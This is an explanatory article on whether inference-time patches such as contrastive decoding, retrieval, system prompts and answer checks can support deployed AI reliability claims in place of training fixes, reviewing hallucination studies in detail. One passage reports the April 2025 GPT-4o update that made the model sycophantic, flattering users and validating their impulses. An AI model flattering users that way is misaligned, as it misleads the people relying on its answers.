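# Can inference-time patches stand in for training fixes when companies claim an AI system is safe?

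## What are inference-time patches, training fixes and deployed safety claims?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and many search tools run on these models, and all of them sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent output that is false or that the image or document they were given does not support. A company can try to reduce hallucinations with a training fix, which changes the model itself through further training. It can also use an inference-time patch, which leaves the model unchanged and acts while the model runs, such as a document search or a program that checks the answers. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) A deployed safety claim is a company's statement that a product people are using has a specific safety or reliability property. Whether a patch can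 support such a claim as well as a training fix can depends a good deal on where in the system each one acts.

### How a language model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. A model stores what it learns from its training data in its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Models usually have between a billion and a trillion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026).

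Training sets the weights. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes three stages. In pretraining, the network receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82, and a probability of 0.08 gives a loss of 2.5. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this over a huge amount of text. Instruction tuning applies the same procedure to example requests paired with good responses. The last stage is preference alignment, in which a judge, usually a person, marks the better of two candidate answers and the program adjusts the weights to favor it. The weights then stay fixed until somebody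 trains the model again.

When a user types a request, the network turns the text so far into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens.

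| Next token | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

For "all", *e* to the power 1.2 is 3.32, the four such terms add up to 7.49, and 3.32 divided by 7.49 is 0.44.

Decoding is the step that picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so here it produces "all" every time. Sampling picks a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to a dart landing on a line divided into pieces, where each piece's length is proportional to its token's probability. Here, "the" comes up about one time in three. The system adds the chosen token to the text, the network computes new logits, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

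Greedy decoding tends to produce generic, repetitive text, while plain sampling occasionally picks one of the thousands of improbable tokens. Aboulalaâ calculates that if 3% of the probability lies on implausible tokens, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one. Everything after that token then builds on the mistake. Products therefore usually sample from adjusted probabilities. The last column of the table shows the effect of one adjustment, temperature. Dividing the logits by 0.5 before the softmax step makes the most likely token even more likely.

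Whether a statement is true plays no part in this arithmetic. As Aboulalaâ puts it, "High probability therefore means typical, not correct". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example in which researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of one author's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. A network can learn spelling from patterns in text, but a rarely mentioned fact about one person mostly doesn't follow such patterns.

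### Four places to treat a fault

Suppose a provider wants a model to continue "So long and thanks for" with "the" instead of "all". It can change the model's weights through further training. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference alignment in which people compare answers and training makes the kind they preferred more probable. After enough training, the network itself computes a lower logit for "all". But the same weights compute the logits for every other text too, and contexts with similar continuations get similar internal representations, so what the model learns in one context carries over to similar ones. A training fix can therefore work on questions that weren't in the training data, but it can also change answers that nobody meant to change.

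The provider could instead change how each token is chosen. Contrastive decoding does this by subtracting the scores of a weaker or deliberately degraded run from those of the normal run. If the subtraction takes 0.5 off "all" and nothing off the others, "all" drops from 1.2 to 0.7 and greedy decoding picks "the", which scores 0.9. The network still computes 1.2 for "all".

An inference-time patch can also change the model's input. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents relevant to the question and adds them to the input, which changes the logits. A system prompt, the provider's standing instructions at the top of every conversation, works the same way. System prompts can be long, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words. Jurafsky and Martin state that prompting does not update the weights. It changes only the context and the activity inside the network.

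The provider can also let the model finish and check the answer afterwards. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026) gives the example of SelfCheckGPT, a method that looks for inconsistencies between answers, on the reasoning that invented details tend to vary from one random draw to the next. The three dissertation titles would presumably have failed this check. Because a check only detects problems, the product must still withhold the failed answer, rewrite it, or decline to answer, which researchers call abstention.

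Inference-time patches change how an AI system behaves without changing the model's weights. They include decoding rules, retrieved documents, system prompts, and checks or filters on inputs or outputs. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) draws the same line, describing inference-time interventions as steering a model "without altering weights". Other papers group methods differently. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) separates prevention, before or during base training, from mitigation afterwards, so it groups RLHF with retrieval although RLHF changes the weights. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) puts prompting in a separate category. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains answer-checking, normally an add-on, into the model. Readers therefore cannot tell from the word "mitigations"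 in a company document whether any weights changed.

### Why providers reach for patches

Inference-time patches are attractive because they are fast. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts how an update on 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic, so that it flattered users and validated their doubts and impulses. By 29 April, the blogger Simon Willison (2025) had quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that a first fix had gone out "last night", and had shown that the fix changed the system message. OpenAI had also begun restoring an earlier version of the model on 28 April. It then announced further work on training techniques, system prompts and guardrails in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The system message was changed within four days of the faulty update, when the changes to training were still being planned.

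Access is as important a reason for using patches as speed. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains why: training is costly to update, and a firm that uses somebody else's model through a text-only interface cannot reach the weights, though it can still wrap a patch around the model. The paper is mainly about filters against misuse, but the same reasons apply to patches against false statements. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) calls training-free interventions "a dominant paradigm" among methods against hallucination in models that read images.

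A firm in that position cannot use every patch. Contrastive decoding needs the logits, which the seller may not expose, and that leaves retrieval, prompts and checks. Patches are cheap to build, but they also cost money to run. A training fix is paid for once, whereas a patch runs on every request. Xu and colleagues warn that deep safety analysis adds delay and token costs, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) similarly notes that retrieval adds delay and complexity. With enough traffic, a firm could well end up paying more for a patch than for a training fix.

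Large providers tend to use both inference-time patches and training fixes. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of any one does less harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes similar layers. An assessor will therefore usually have to work out how much of a product's claimed safety depends on the patches.

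### What a safety claim has to state

The claim "our assistant is reliable" is too vague to check. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries use a stricter form, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces it to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and cites a definition of it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". AI companies have begun to borrow the idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes such cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation is hard. A claim about one product's error rate covers much less than a safety case, but it must similarly specify the system and its configuration, the fault, the conditions of use, the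 rate and the evidence. The following invented claim does so.

> Release 3 of the assistant makes a false statement in reply to at most 2% of English-language questions about warranty terms, and declines to answer at most 10%. These figures apply when it samples at temperature 0.5 with the March document index and the answer check switched on. They are supported by tests in April, in which staff hand-graded its answers to 5,000 real customer questions.

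A safety claim has to specify the inference settings because the same weights behave differently under different settings. In the toy example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1 and 0.95 at temperature 0.1, so a test at one temperature is poor evidence about behavior at the other. If the claim relies on a patch, the patch is part of the system and has to be specified too, including the date of the document index.

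Definitions of the fault also vary. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". Yona and colleagues, from Google Research and Tel Aviv University, propose counting only confident errors, so a suitably hedged wrong answer would not be a hallucination. That definition is defensible, but a provider that switched to it from OpenAI's could report a lower hallucination rate without correcting any false statements.

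Most claims about hallucination hold only within defined operating boundaries, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a category for such claims. Yona and colleagues point out that tests on well-known facts can hide how badly models do on obscure ones. According to *Large Language Models Hallucination*, retrieval is less reliable in languages with few trustworthy sources.

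The rate causes the most confusion because it can be calculated per question asked or per question answered. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Per question asked, errors fell from 75% to 26%, a drop of about two thirds. Per question answered, they fell from 76% (75 out of 99) to 54% (26 out of 48), a drop of less than a third. Both calculations are correct, so a provider can report whichever makes its model look better.

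Abstention also withholds correct answers, so an error rate is close to meaningless without the abstention rate. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and attaches a confidence score to each answer. The scores were well calibrated, meaning that answers with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. But they separated right answers from wrong ones rather poorly, with a randomly chosen right answer outscoring a randomly chosen wrong one only 71% of the time. As a result, withholding enough low-confidence answers to cut the error rate to 5% meant losing 52% of the correct ones. At 85%, the highest figure they found in the literature for realistic factual questions, the loss was still about 28%.

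Feakins and colleagues argue that the AI field's safety arguments rely too heavily on tests at the point of release, in which developers looked for problems and found none. Aircraft engines, they argue, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and testing with bird strikes is one step in a longer argument. Their criticism applies more strongly to some claims than to others. A large and fair sample of warranty questions is good evidence for a 2% error rate on those questions, but it gives little idea why the rate is 2%, and so little idea of what would change it.

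### Three senses of "substitute"

A patch and a training fix can produce the same failure rate for different reasons, so it matters what "substitute" means. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions falsely. One provider could cut that to 2% by adding a check that stops four in five false answers, and another could do so by retraining the model.

On that test, the check has substituted for retraining. Parity on a test is the easiest kind to show, because it requires only a benchmark and two sets of runs. It is also easy to overrate. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* reports that most studies of hallucination remedies mainly report hallucination rates and give limited attention to how informative the answers remain.

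Parity under change is more demanding. It means the same error rate even after the provider swaps in a new model, the documents go out of date, or a different public starts asking questions. If new customers ask about matters where the check stops only half of the false answers, the error rate rises to 5%. The retrained model might do worse on those questions too. Patches have an advantage when a provider replaces its model, because a document search can be moved to the new model, while a training fix is lost with the old weights unless somebody repeats the training. The search would still need fresh tests to show whether it works as well with the new model.

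Parity under failure concerns what happens when the check breaks, times out, or is switched off to save money. The model with the check goes back to a 10% error rate, five times the claimed rate, while the retrained one stays at 2%. Averages can hide this. If the check is down 5% of the time, the long-run error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10%, or 2.4%, but anyone who asks during an outage faces the 10% rate. The average may be all that matters for warranty questions, but it isn't for drug doses. Such worries are part of the reason safety engineers keep to a hierarchy of risk control, with safer design first, protective measures second, and warnings and training last. A provider can reduce the problem by making the product stop answering whenever the check is down, so that users get no answer instead of a false one. The safety claim then has to include that arrangement, because it is part of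 the system.

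## Does contrastive decoding reduce hallucinations?

Researchers have tested contrastive decoding in unusual detail, examining why scores change as well as by how much. The method began with text in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), where Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues ran a large "expert" language model alongside a small "amateur" one. They scored each possible next token by its log probability under the expert minus its log probability under the amateur. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) gives GPT2-XL and GPT2-Small, two sizes of the same OpenAI model, as a typical pair. The idea is that a small model has the same faults as a large one in a stronger form, so the subtraction should remove those faults and keep what only the large model has learned.

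On its own, this score rewards nonsense. A token with a probability of one in a million under the expert and one in a billion under the amateur scores 6.9, while a sensible token with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 scores only 0.7. The method therefore includes an adaptive plausibility constraint, which discards any token far less probable than the expert's top choice. A token *y* stays in the running only if

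> p(*y*) ≥ β × p(most probable token)

where β is a number between 0 and 1, and usually 0.1 in later work. In the "So long and thanks for" example, the top token has a probability of 0.44, so the bar is 0.044 and all four tokens clear it. If "all" had a probability of 0.95, the bar would be 0.095 and the other three would drop out.

### One model, run twice

Models that read images often describe objects that aren't there. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, put much of this down to habits learned from text. They gave a model a picture of a black banana and gradually added noise to it. As the picture got worse, the probability of "black" fell and the model leaned toward "yellow" and "green", the usual colors of bananas. A run on a noisy picture should therefore expose the habit, and subtracting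 that run should cancel it. The expert and the amateur are now the same model:

> contrastive logit = (1 + α) × normal logit − α × degraded-run logit

The number α sets the strength of the contrast and is usually 1. The plausibility constraint still applies and uses the probabilities from the normal run.

Three widely used versions differ in how they degrade the second run. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), from Leng and colleagues, adds random noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image and adds a misleading instruction. In *CONCOR*, for instance, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) told the model that it was "a confused objects detector". Self-introspective decoding (SID) leaves the input image and instruction unchanged but discards most of the image information inside the network. LLaVA-1.5, the open model used in most of these studies, turns a picture into 576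 visual tokens, and SID passes on only the 100 with the least weight in the model's early layers.

Contrastive decoding can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. For example, take α = 1 and a question about whether there is a dog in a photograph that doesn't contain one. The normal run gives "Yes" a logit of 1 and "No" a logit of 2, so "No" has a probability of 73%. The degraded run gives "Yes" a logit of −1 and "No" a logit of 3. Contrastive decoding computes 2 × 1 − (−1) = 3 for "Yes" and 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 for "No", so the answer flips to "Yes", with a probability of 88%. The constraint doesn't prevent this, because "Yes" had a probability of 27% in the normal run, well above a tenth of 73%.

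The answer flips because the degraded run favors "No", as it might for almost any object when noise hides the picture. The calculation uses only the logits, so the same logits would produce the same flip if the photograph did contain a dog, and the flip would then be a correction.

### The first results

Leng and colleagues tested VCD mainly on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. In half of the questions, the object is there. The absent objects come from three lists: random objects, popular objects, and "adversarial" objects that often appear alongside something in the picture, such as a fork when there is a dining table. With photographs from three collections (COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA), that makes nine subsets of 3,000 questions each.

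On COCO's random subset, VCD raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 from 83.3% to 87.7%. The largest gain for any model and subset was 5.8 points. But the 83.3% baseline came from sampling, which is a poor way to answer a yes/no question. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 70%, sampling picks the wrong answer 30% of the time, while greedy decoding always picks the right one.

Leng and colleagues stated that their baseline was sampling, and their supplement includes the figures for greedy decoding: 87.1% without VCD and 88.5% with it. Switching to greedy decoding alone therefore accounts for 3.8 of the 4.4 points. Greedy decoding also takes about as long as sampling, whereas VCD has to run the model twice for each token. *CRoPS* (2026) reports 550 seconds for VCD and 510 for SID on a job that took 215 seconds with plain sampling.

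### More correct answers and more invented objects

The remaining 1.4 points could still have been a real reduction in hallucinations. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, NeurIPS 2025) compared VCD with greedy decoding and recorded how often the model answered "Yes". The table gives its results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion weights on two of the subsets.

| Subset and method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Real objects found (of 1,500) | Absent objects reported (of 1,500) |
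|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random, greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | about 1,145 | about 32 |
| COCO random, greedy with VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | about 1,275 | about 117 |
| GQA adversarial, greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | about 1,274 | about 347 |
| GQA adversarial, greedy with VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | about 1,370 | about 530 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the first two because exactly half of the questions concern absent objects. On COCO's random subset, LLaVA-1.5 found about 130 more real objects with VCD than with greedy decoding, but it also invented about 85 more. Accuracy rose because greedy decoding had produced too few "Yes" answers, 39% when the right share was 50%. On the GQA subset, greedy decoding already produced too many, so VCD's additional "Yes" answers lowered accuracy. VCD is meant to stop a model from inventing objects, but it increased the number of invented objects on both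 subsets and more than tripled it on COCO's.

Leng and colleagues' published precision and recall imply nearly the same counts on COCO's random subset, about 31 invented objects with greedy decoding and 114 with VCD. The accuracy gain on that subset isn't typical either. Across all nine subsets in Yin and colleagues' tables, VCD was more accurate than greedy decoding on two and less accurate on seven, averaging 83.3% against 84.8%.

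The degraded run causes this. On its own, it answered "Yes" to only 28% of the questions in the COCO subset. Yin and colleagues argue that noise makes the model overlook things rather than hallucinate. When they asked LLaVA-1.5 how many uncut fruits were in a picture, it wrongly answered four. As they added noise, the answer fell to three, then two, then none. Subtracting a run that misses objects pushes the model toward reporting objects, whether or not they are there.

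To test this explanation, Yin and colleagues built two sham methods that push the model toward "Yes" without contrastive decoding. One adds a request to answer "Yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. On COCO's random subset, LLaVA-1.5 scored 87.6% with the added request and 89.6% with the forced change, compared with 88.6% for VCD and 87.9% for SID. On the 13-billion-weight version of the model, both shams (90.2% and 90.0%) scored higher than both real methods (89.2% and 87.2%).

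Comparisons like these are placebo controls. The placebo copies the patch's side effects but leaves out its mechanism, as a sugar pill leaves out a drug's active ingredient. If the placebo does as well as the patch, the test gives no reason to believe the mechanism works. Here it does about as well, and it also fails on the same data, the GQA adversarial subset, where the forced change cut accuracy to 76.4%.

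### How the constraint imitates greedy decoding

Many papers still test contrastive decoding with sampling, where the gains come from the plausibility constraint rather than the contrast. Yin and colleagues give the example of a photograph without a cell phone. Asked whether there is one, LLaVA-1.5 gives "Yes" a probability of 8.8% and "No" 91.2%. Greedy decoding always answers correctly, while sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. With β at 0.1, the plausibility constraint removes any answer with a probability below 9.12%, a tenth of that of "No". This rules out "Yes", so sampling answers "No" every time even without the contrast.

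When only two answers are possible, the constraint with β = 0.1 removes the less likely one if its probability is below about 9.1%. Otherwise, sampling can still choose it. The constraint therefore provides only some of the benefit of greedy decoding. This is consistent with LLaVA-1.5's scores on COCO's random subset, which were 83.6% with sampling, 85.4% with sampling plus the constraint, and 87.1% with greedy decoding.

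VCD scored 87.8% in the same sampling test, so the constraint accounts for 1.8 points of its 4.2-point gain. Yin and colleagues' claim that the constraint accounts for nearly all the gains of contrastive decoding is too strong for this subset. The push toward "Yes" probably produced much of the remaining gain, since the share of "Yes" answers rose from 39.8% to 46.4%. On COCO's adversarial subset, where that push does more harm, the constraint alone scored 81.8% and VCD scored 81.1%.

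### Looking inside the network

A rise in "Yes" answers doesn't rule out that the contrast also does something useful. It might push harder toward "Yes" when the object is really there. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, looked for such a difference in July 2026. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, is one that handles images as well as text.)

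Bendre and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens. A language model processes its input in a series of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into logits. The logit lens converts an earlier layer's output instead, which gives the answer the model would have produced if it had stopped there. At each layer of LLaVA-1.5, they subtracted the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes" in both the normal run and the degraded run. The difference between the two results is the push that contrastive decoding gives the answer.

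In the VCD test on 9,000 questions from the COCO part of POPE, the model wrongly answered "Yes" to 257 and rightly answered "Yes" to 3,453. A useful contrast would push the wrong answers toward "No" more than the right ones. The AUC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong "Yes" gets more of a push toward "No" than a randomly chosen right one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. VCD scored 0.523 at the final layer, with a 95% confidence interval that includes 0.5. It pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further toward "Yes".

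ICD and SID did better, with AUCs of 0.639 and 0.691. But SID still pushed both groups toward "Yes", although it pushed the wrong answers less. ICD pushed the wrong answers toward "No", but only by an average of 0.17. The typical gap between the two logits was 3.16, so a push that small would hardly ever change an answer.

The model had the information needed for a useful correction. Bendre and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity, and by layer 8 of 32 it could predict quite reliably whether the object was in the picture. But the degraded runs contained much of the same information, so subtracting them from the normal ones removed a good part of what would have distinguished real objects from invented ones.

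A result close to 0.5 can also come from a test too insensitive to detect a selective effect. Bendre and colleagues checked for this by testing an artificial push designed to be selective, which scored 0.885. They estimate that the test would have detected a selective effect 24 times smaller than VCD's actual push. The finding of no useful effect looks solid for this model and these questions.

They also tried the simplest placebo, which adds the same number to the "Yes" score for every question. Adding 0.84 gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.04% for both VCD and ICD, and 85.89% for SID. The comparison is slightly unfair, because they picked 0.84 by trying many values on the same questions. A second version avoids this problem by replacing VCD's varying push toward "Yes" with its own average, 1.23, which raised accuracy from 85.04% to 86.48%. The same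 change improved SID but lowered ICD's accuracy by 0.11 points. So for VCD and SID, varying the push from picture to picture made the answers less accurate, even though that variation is the only part of the method that could respond to what a picture shows.

### Captions

Few people use an image-reading model only to ask yes/no questions. For longer descriptions, the usual test is CHAIR, which compares the objects in a generated caption with those people have marked in the photograph. CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one invented object, and CHAIR-I is the share of object mentions that are invented. Bendre and colleagues measured both for three models on 500 photographs. The table shows CHAIR-S in percent (lower is better), with β at 0.1 wherever the constraint applies.

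| Decoding method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD and constraint | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with SID and constraint | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding had the lowest rate of faulty captions on all three models, and the constraint alone came second on two of them. VCD and SID already include the constraint, so the fourth row shows the effect of removing the contrast. Removing it from VCD lowers the rate by about four or five points on every model. On these figures, the contrast cancels most of the constraint's benefit.

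SID on LLaVA-1.5 is an exception, with 51.8% against 53.4% for the constraint alone, and there is some sign that the effect is real. Bendre and colleagues identified the object names among the ten highest-scoring candidates at every step of a caption. On LLaVA-1.5, SID raised the scores of 59% of the real objects and lowered the scores of 61% of the invented ones, as intended. No other combination of method and model showed this pattern clearly, and SID was worse than the constraint alone on the other two models. With 500 captions, though, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about two points, so the 1.6-point difference could be due to chance.

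Random noise did at least as well as the contrastive term in both methods. As a control, Bendre and colleagues replaced that term with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and kept the constraint. Noise matched to VCD gave a hallucination rate of 51.4%, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself. Noise matched to SID gave 51.5%, compared with 51.8%. Random numbers contain no information about the picture, so their small lead over the constraint alone is presumably chance.

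Yin and colleagues had already found that adding the contrast to greedy decoding makes hallucination worse. On LLaVA-1.5, 21.6% of greedy captions contained an invented object, compared with 25.4% with VCD and 24.9% with SID. These rates are much lower than those Bendre and colleagues found for the same model, probably because the tests differed in ways such as caption length, so only comparisons within each paper are very informative.

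CHAIR-S also depends on how many objects a model names. Chen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 continue captions after either a neutral filler passage or one full of colors and adjectives. Neither passage named any new objects. After the colorful passage, 31.7% of the continuations contained an invented object, compared with 20.0% after the neutral one. The increase came from the model naming more objects, since the share of object mentions that were invented hardly changed (24.1% and 23.7%). Chen and colleagues also found that contrastive decoding makes captions more descriptive under sampling, which may explain some of the harm in captions.

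### The case for contrastive decoding

The best evidence in favor comes from *CONCOR*, published in November 2026. Chen and colleagues designed their test so that a general push toward "Yes" couldn't influence it. They gave the model a picture and the names of five objects, labeled A to E, only one of which was in the picture. They rotated the names through the five letters so that a preference for one letter would cancel out. They measured whether the contrast raised the score of the object in the picture by more than it raised the scores of the other four on average, before any constraint took effect.

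VCD again did badly, favoring the true object in only 41.6% of 2,000 questions on LLaVA-1.5. SID favored it in 74.7% and ICD in 93.6%. A fourth variant, AvisC, whose degraded run keeps only the visual tokens that attract unusually high attention, reached 98.3%. Accuracy was 71.1% without contrast. It fell to 69.2% with VCD and rose to 77.5% with ICD, 81.5% with SID and 83.1% with AvisC. These results count against Yin and colleagues' view that the gains are "entirely unrelated" to reducing hallucinations, because some ways of degrading the second run do seem to favor what is in the picture.

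But Chen and colleagues used sampling throughout, so some or all of the improvement may come from wider gaps between logits. Suppose the degraded run halves every logit. A true object with a logit of 2 and a false one with a logit of 1 become 3 and 1.5 after the subtraction, so the true object's lead grows from 1 to 1.5. Sampling would then pick the true object more often, although the contrast has added no information about the picture. Greedy decoding would have picked it anyway, so repeating the test with greedy decoding would show how much of the improvement comes from the wider gaps.

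Existing results suggest that a good deal of it may be. Chen and colleagues also ran AvisC on the COCO part of POPE, where it increased the share of real objects found from 74.4% to 76.0% and reduced the share of absent objects reported from 8.1% to 7.0%. They took this as a sign of real improvement, since a push toward "Yes" would have raised both shares. Greedy decoding does better on both measures. Bendre and colleagues' counts for the same model and the same part of POPE work out to 76.7% of real objects found and 5.7% of absent ones reported.

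*CONCOR* also shows that a patch that works on one model may not work on another. ICD favored the true object in 93.6% of questions on the smaller LLaVA-1.5. On InstructBLIP-13B, another open model, it did so in only 5.6%, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%. AvisC improved accuracy on all four models in the study, but it did slightly worse than plain sampling in full captions. On LLaVA-1.5, 48.0% of captions contained hallucinations with AvisC, compared with 46.4% with plain sampling.

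Newer variants try to apply the contrast more selectively. Huang, Zhang and Luo (2026), in *CHASD*, apply it only when the most probable token has a probability below 0.5, and add noise only to the parts of the picture that the model is attending to. They report large gains over greedy decoding. On POPE's random questions, for example, LLaVA-1.5's average score across the three photograph collections rose from 81.2% to 88.6%.

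Huang and colleagues report surprisingly low scores for greedy decoding. For the same model, Yin and colleagues' greedy results average 88.4% on the random questions, 85.0% on the popular ones and 81.1% on the adversarial ones. That is practically the same as the 88.6%, 84.7% and 80.6% that Huang and colleagues report for their own method. Their greedy scores are even below those that Leng and colleagues got by sampling. A difference in prompts could explain the low baseline, but the improvement is hard to accept as it stands. The mechanism is also puzzling. When "Yes" and "No" share nearly all the probability, one of them almost always has at least 0.5, so the contrast should rarely switch on in a yes/no test.

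Huang and colleagues also report gains on captions. On AMBER, a different test of image descriptions, 31.5% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained hallucinations with greedy decoding, compared with 24.7% with their method and 19.4% with SID. This conflicts with Bendre and colleagues' finding that greedy decoding beats SID, though the two teams used different caption tests. The doubt about the greedy baseline applies here too, but these results are the main evidence that contrastive methods can do better than greedy decoding in longer text.

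Other recent papers leave the question open because of how they set up the comparison. *Contrast Where It Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports its improved variant's gains over "Regular" decoding, the label that Leng and colleagues used for sampling. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) runs its own method with greedy decoding but follows the original VCD paper in running VCD with nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens. This puts VCD at a disadvantage. Fairer comparisons include *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (2026), which uses greedy decoding for every method it compares, and *SAKED* (2026), which includes greedy decoding as a baseline on five models.

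Li and colleagues also found a problem with the theory behind VCD. They took 136 cases in which LLaVA-1.5 had reported an absent object, and covered the part of the picture the model seemed to be relying on, which showed a different object. This corrected 23.5% of the errors, while covering an equal area elsewhere corrected 2.2%. In the cases corrected by covering the other object, the model had been using the picture but was misled by the wrong part of it. VCD wouldn't be expected to fix such errors, because it subtracts a run that exposes habits learned from text.

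The critical studies also have limits. Bendre and colleagues tested models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and Yin and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion, all small by current standards. CHAIR covers only 80 types of object and a fixed list of synonyms, so it misses any invented object outside that list. The layer-by-layer analysis was done on one model and one yes/no test. Neither team tested the original form of contrastive decoding, which uses two text models, or relatives such as DoLa, which contrasts layers within a single text model. Their results are strongest against VCD, which failed in all three independent studies, and weaker against SID and AvisC.

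Even a correct measurement of VCD can therefore mislead the people who rely on it. Suppose a provider runs LLaVA-1.5 with sampling, switches VCD on, and sees accuracy on COCO's random questions rise from 83.3% to 87.7%. A customer who already uses greedy decoding would gain only 1.4 points on the same questions. If that customer's questions were more like GQA's adversarial ones, accuracy would fall by about three points, and the model would report roughly 50% more objects that aren't there.

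## Do other decoding methods hold up better?

Visual contrastive decoding did badly largely because a noisy picture is a poor guide to hallucinations. Three methods for text use other signals. DoLa compares a model's last layer with an earlier one. Context-aware decoding compares a model's predictions with and without a document. Inference-time intervention acts before decoding, pushing the network's internal activity in a direction associated with true statements. Context-aware decoding has the best record of the three, though mainly where a document holds the answer and the model would otherwise ignore it.

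### DoLa

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) builds its method on the theory that networks add factual knowledge in their later layers. In its example about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is about equally probable at every layer, while the right answer, "Olympia", becomes more probable in the later ones.

For each token, DoLa uses the logit lens to read predictions from a set of candidate layers. It picks the layer whose predictions differ most from the final layer's, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard distance between two probability distributions. It then discards implausible tokens, using the same constraint as contrastive decoding, and scores the rest:

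> score = log(final-layer probability) − log(early-layer probability)

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.5 at both layers and "Olympia" rises from 0.03 to 0.3. "Seattle" scores 0 and "Olympia" scores 2.3, so after a softmax step, greedy decoding picks "Olympia".

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four sizes of Meta's first LLaMA model, mainly with TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of false beliefs, such as how long to wait before reporting a missing person. DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points and increased decoding time by at most 8%.

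The largest gain on the combined measure was for LLaMA-33B, from 31.7% to 49.1%, but this model's false answers also increased, from 37.5% of questions to 43.6%. DoLa reduced how often it replied "I have no comment", which TruthfulQA counts as truthful but uninformative, from 38.1% of questions to 8.2%. For the other three model sizes, false answers fell by 4 to 12 percentage points. A provider could therefore report DoLa's largest gain on the combined measure for the only model that gave more false answers.

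### A scoring error that rewarded long answers

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version. The tester adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each candidate answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. Log probabilities are never above zero, so extra tokens can't raise the total. DoLa's scores become log probabilities only after a softmax step, and Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found that Chuang and colleagues had left this step out. The raw scores were all positive, so every extra token raised an answer's total. A ten-token answer averaging 2 per token would score 20 and beat a five-token answer averaging 3, which would score 15. In several TruthfulQA questions, the longest answer is also the right one.

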